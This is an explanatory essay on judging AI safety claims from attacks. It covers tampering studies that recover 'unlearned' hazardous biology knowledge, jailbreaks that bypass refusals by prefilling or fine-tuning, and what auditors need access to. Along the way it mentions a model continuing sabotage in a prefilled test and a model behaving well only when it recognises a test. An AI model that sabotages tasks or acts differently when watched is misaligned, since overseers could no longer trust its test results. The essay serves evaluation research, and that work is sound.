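An attack outside a safety claim can be good evidence about the model even though it doesn't refute the claim. If a tester can get accurate instructions for a weapon by supplying a few words, the model must have learned in training how to produce them, and its refusals were easy to bypass. If a model continues a deception after a tester has written the first step, it may have a tendency to deceive, though that is harder to establish.

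This evidence matters even for a product that accepts only typed prompts, because someone may later find a prompt that achieves what the tester could do only with more access. Researchers can measure how often prompts alone reproduce results obtained with more access.

### Does tampering predict jailbreaks?

Testing a model with prompts finds only the failures those prompts bring out, so the worst answer testers get is a lower bound on how bad the answers could be. Engineers deal with a similar problem by designing buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models by testing them under tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations.

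They started with a finished open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, and used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model for each method, and one more version published by other researchers brought the total to 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio.

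The researchers then attacked the models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting its least important weights or fine-tuning it. The table shows test scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
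| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Before any attack, the altered models did little better than guessing. Tampering restored most of the lost score in every model except the last, which had become nearly useless. Its score on a conversation test had fallen from 78% to 12%, and it often struggled to write fluently.

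For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that the researchers working on the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models. The second result is more useful for judging a safety claim, because the developer doesn't know what future attackers will try either.

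Milder tampering helped to show which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Models that recovered more knowledge after pruning (deleting weights) or after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. The relationship was weaker for the institute's attacks. The researchers also used results from four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompting. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly improved the predictions, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

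### How cautious is the estimate?

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The estimate can still be too low, as it was for five models under the institute's attacks. The original Llama also scored slightly higher after the best prompt attack than after the best tampering.

The score after tampering can also be much too high as an estimate of what prompts can extract. The best prompt attack gained only two points on the model with representation rerouting, while tampering gained 40. If nobody outside the company can tamper with that model, the 66% score after tampering greatly overstates what outsiders have so far been able to get from it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that somebody will soon find a prompt that extracts the knowledge, although a low score after serious tampering is strong evidence that prompts won't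 extract it.

The study also covers only one family of fairly small models. Success in restoring WMDP-Bio scores was a poor predictor of how the models would do on the institute's own biology test, so an estimate for one task may not apply to another. The researchers repeated the work on nine models with different refusal training, including one that its developers had trained to comply with every request. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether the two kinds of attack succeed on the same models.

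### Did the attack reveal the behaviour or create it?

A tester with enough harmful text could train almost any model to give harmful answers. The result is evidence about the original model only if the attack revealed an ability or tendency that was already there.

In a single training step, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 64 passages from biology papers that contained no hazardous material. Scores rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Each passage had at most 512 tokens, so the set had at most 32,768, about the length of a long short story. A model can't learn hazardous biology from so little text, especially when the text was chosen to exclude it. The knowledge must have stayed in the weights, and the unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

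A stronger test would give the same treatment to a model that had never learned the material. Che and colleagues had no such model, because all of theirs came from Llama 3. The *Deep Ignorance* study offers a rough substitute, since its models were trained on data with the dangerous texts filtered out. They substantially resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, about 9,000 times as much text as in the single-step experiment. The models and the training differed, but such a large gap suggests that the Llama models were recovering knowledge that the filtered models had to learn.

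Even without a comparison model, the amount of training an attack needs helps show what the model already knew. Che and colleagues say that unlearning can be undone within 16 training steps, although their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50. Even 50 steps is tiny compared with the training that gave the model its knowledge. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss took much more training, so it is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could make from the model than of what the model already knew.

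Testers can also check whether the output contains information that the attack didn't supply. Che and colleagues designed each prompt attack to work for every question, so it couldn't contain the right answers. In one method, they also hid the answer options from the program that searched for effective wording, to keep them from leaking into the prompt. A similar check works for prefilling. If the prefill is a short phrase of agreement, it contains no chemistry, so any correct chemistry after it comes from the model. If the tester supplies the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, some of the content may be the tester's, so only what follows should count.

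An experiment that changes a model's activations needs a control for the disturbance itself. In the prefilling experiments, Kwon replaced activations at the start of a prefilled answer with average activations from harmful requests, and the model went back to refusing every time. Average activations from harmless requests had exactly the same effect, so the replacement had interrupted the answer, and the result doesn't show that a restored signal of harm brings back refusals. Adding only the direction in the activations that marks harm was a gentler change, and it had an effect beyond the disturbance. It restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

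### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from model A. Model B has the same design but was never trained on that material. Testers fine-tune both models on the same 30,000 tokens of harmless biology, then give them a 1,000-question test. These numbers are invented.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after unlearning | 30% | 66% | 36 points |
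| B, never learned the material | 27% | 35% | 8 points |

The fine-tuning taught B something, perhaps how to handle the format of the test, and it presumably taught A the same. The part of A's gain that came from knowledge it already had is then roughly

(66 − 30) − (35 − 27) = 28 points

Suppose B needs 50 million tokens, including hazardous papers, to reach 66%. Suppose also that the harmless texts contained the answers to 50 questions, and that A still scores 65% when the testers leave those questions out. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the unlearning failed to remove the knowledge.

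If B had instead risen to 60%, its gain would have been 33 points and the difference only three, so the attack would have created most of the ability. That would still worry the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone could cheaply teach such a model dangerous biology, but it would not show that the unlearning had failed.

The subtraction can overstate A's prior knowledge. A may have kept related knowledge that helps it learn new facts faster than B, and the formula counts those new facts as knowledge A already had. Testers can reduce this error by making sure B has learned the related, harmless parts of biology as well as A has.

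### Tendencies are easier to create than abilities

A model can learn to comply with harmful requests from a few examples, though it can't learn virology from so few. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it answer most harmful requests, which showed that its refusals were easy to remove. The result does not show that the original model was inclined to help criminals, because the training taught it to do so.

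Developers face the same problem when they use prefilling in their own alignment tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Outside evaluators gave Mythos 5 the record of a task in which sabotage was already under way, so they had supplied the behaviour they were testing for. If they had reported only that the model continued the sabotage, the result would have been hard to interpret, because language models generally continue the text they are given.

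The evaluators' comparison with earlier models is more informative. If all the models received comparable openings, the opening alone can't explain why Mythos 5 continued the sabotage more often. But Mythos 5 might be more likely than the earlier models to continue any behaviour that appears to be its own. To check this, testers could give the same models openings with a harmless oddity, such as an unusual way of naming files. If Mythos 5 also continued those more often, the sabotage result would mainly reflect this general consistency. If it continued only the sabotage more often, the result would be much better evidence of a harmful tendency.

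### Finks and antidotes

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how to tell what an object is disposed to do when testing it may change it. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) credits C. B. Martin with refuting the obvious definition, on which an object is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s.

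Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that reacts when a conductor touches the wire by "making the wire live for the duration of the contact" (quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). Anyone who tests the wire will find a current and conclude that it was already live, although it was dead until they touched it. Fine-tuning that teaches a model a new harmful behaviour misleads testers in the same way.

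The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever something touches it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it, and he points out that a fast circuit breaker works like this. Fable 5's safeguards can mislead testers in a similar way. When a classifier blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers it, a harmless answer is little evidence of what Fable 5 would have written.

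Lewis's solution is to look for a cause inside the object. Roughly, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it now has some intrinsic property B that, together with the blow, would cause it to break if it were struck and kept B for long enough. B must also be the glass's whole contribution to the breaking. A glass that has only part of B and gains the rest when struck was not fragile beforehand. By this standard, a model that knows general chemistry but learns the crucial step from a tester's examples did not already have the dangerous ability.

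Some things block a disposition without removing it. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, gives the example of a person who takes an antidote and then swallows a poison. The poison is still poisonous, but it doesn't kill because the antidote has changed the conditions it needs. Bird also describes an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin and bites his tongue, but who, on Bird's account, may be irascible throughout. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would be similar, and its good results would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

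Bird objects to including the exceptions in the description, for example by defining a poison as something that kills when no antidote to any poison is present. Bird argues that nobody can know all the antidotes, and that the new description explains less. Someone who has taken an antidote to arsenic can still die of a snakebite, but the new description doesn't explain that death, because an antidote is present. A developer who says that its model refuses harmful requests "unless something interferes with its safeguards" faces the first of these problems, because nobody can list everything that might interfere.

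### Is a safe model like a packed glass?

A fragile glass in a well-packed box will survive a fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that many philosophers still consider the glass disposed to break when struck, and think the packing only prevents it from breaking. Others, including Choi and Gundersen, reply that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. A critic who says a model is "really" dangerous underneath its safeguards takes the first view, while a developer who says the attack removed the safeguards takes the second.

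The comparison works well for classifiers, which surround the model as packing surrounds a glass. If someone switches them off and gets a harmful answer, this shows that the model was capable of giving that answer all along. But it doesn't show that the product with its classifiers was unsafe, just as a glass that breaks outside its box doesn't show that the packing was bad.

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, explain why both sides can be right. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. If a fail-safe mechanism drops control rods into the pile when radiation rises, the uranium itself is still disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and working mechanism is not. Likewise, a model can be disposed to give weapon instructions while the hosted product that contains it is not. The dispute is then about whether the safety claim covered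 the model or the product.

Refusal training fits the comparison less well because it changes the weights, so it is more like treating the glass than packing it. Handfield and Bird imagine a sorcerer who gives a glass a built-in property that would make it unbreakable the moment anything struck it. They argue that this glass is not fragile. Lewis disagrees and allows one object to have opposite dispositions at the same time. For a model, it is clearer to name the stimulus each time. Llama 2 had both a disposition to refuse typed requests and a disposition to answer many of the same requests when someone supplied the opening words of its reply.

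The comparison to unpacking a glass fails when an attack adds something new, as fine-tuning can by giving a model knowledge it never had. Extensive retraining is more like melting the glass and making a thinner one. If the new glass broke, we would learn almost nothing about the first. Most real attacks fall between removing a safeguard and remaking the model, so testers need to measure how much an attack added.

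Another pair of Lewis's examples helps clarify the word "dangerous". A man hates the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and tears apart any dish he hears make it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but Lewis thinks calling it fragile would be misleading at best. HIV kills mostly by weakening the body's defences against other infections, but we still call it lethal. "Inclined to help with weapons" is like "fragile" because it describes how the model itself responds, while "dangerous to release" is like "lethal" because it describes the eventual result, even if other people or causes help bring it about. If many people can and will remove an open-weight model's refusals, releasing it can be dangerous even though the unmodified model refuses reliably.

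### What access do auditors need?

Outsiders can't run most of these tests from a chat window. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where they can also study the activations and weights and fine-tune the model. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests. At the time, most publicly known outside audits of leading private models had been black-box.

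Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems than black-box audits, even when the public can use a product only through prompts. Fine-tuning lets auditors search for abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box auditors can also study the model and its filters separately, whereas black-box auditors often can't tell which one stopped an answer. Outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, helps auditors judge whether an attack revealed an ability or created it, because they can check whether the model ever saw the relevant material.

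*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is a good reason not to rely on tampering alone, since an auditor who studies only modified copies may learn a lot about the model but very little about the service people use. Auditors need black-box tests to check a claim about the product and white-box tests to judge how much of its safety depends on the safeguards around the model.

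The main objection to deeper access is that someone might leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run tests, including fine-tuning, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They admit that researchers don't yet know how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, and follow confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors in one respect, since AI companies regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors.

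They also conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. If the audit involved tampering, that information should include the controls. A finding that a model gave weapon instructions after fine-tuning could mean that it already had the knowledge or that the auditors had just taught it. Readers can't tell which without knowing how much training the auditors did, what data they used and how a comparison model responded.
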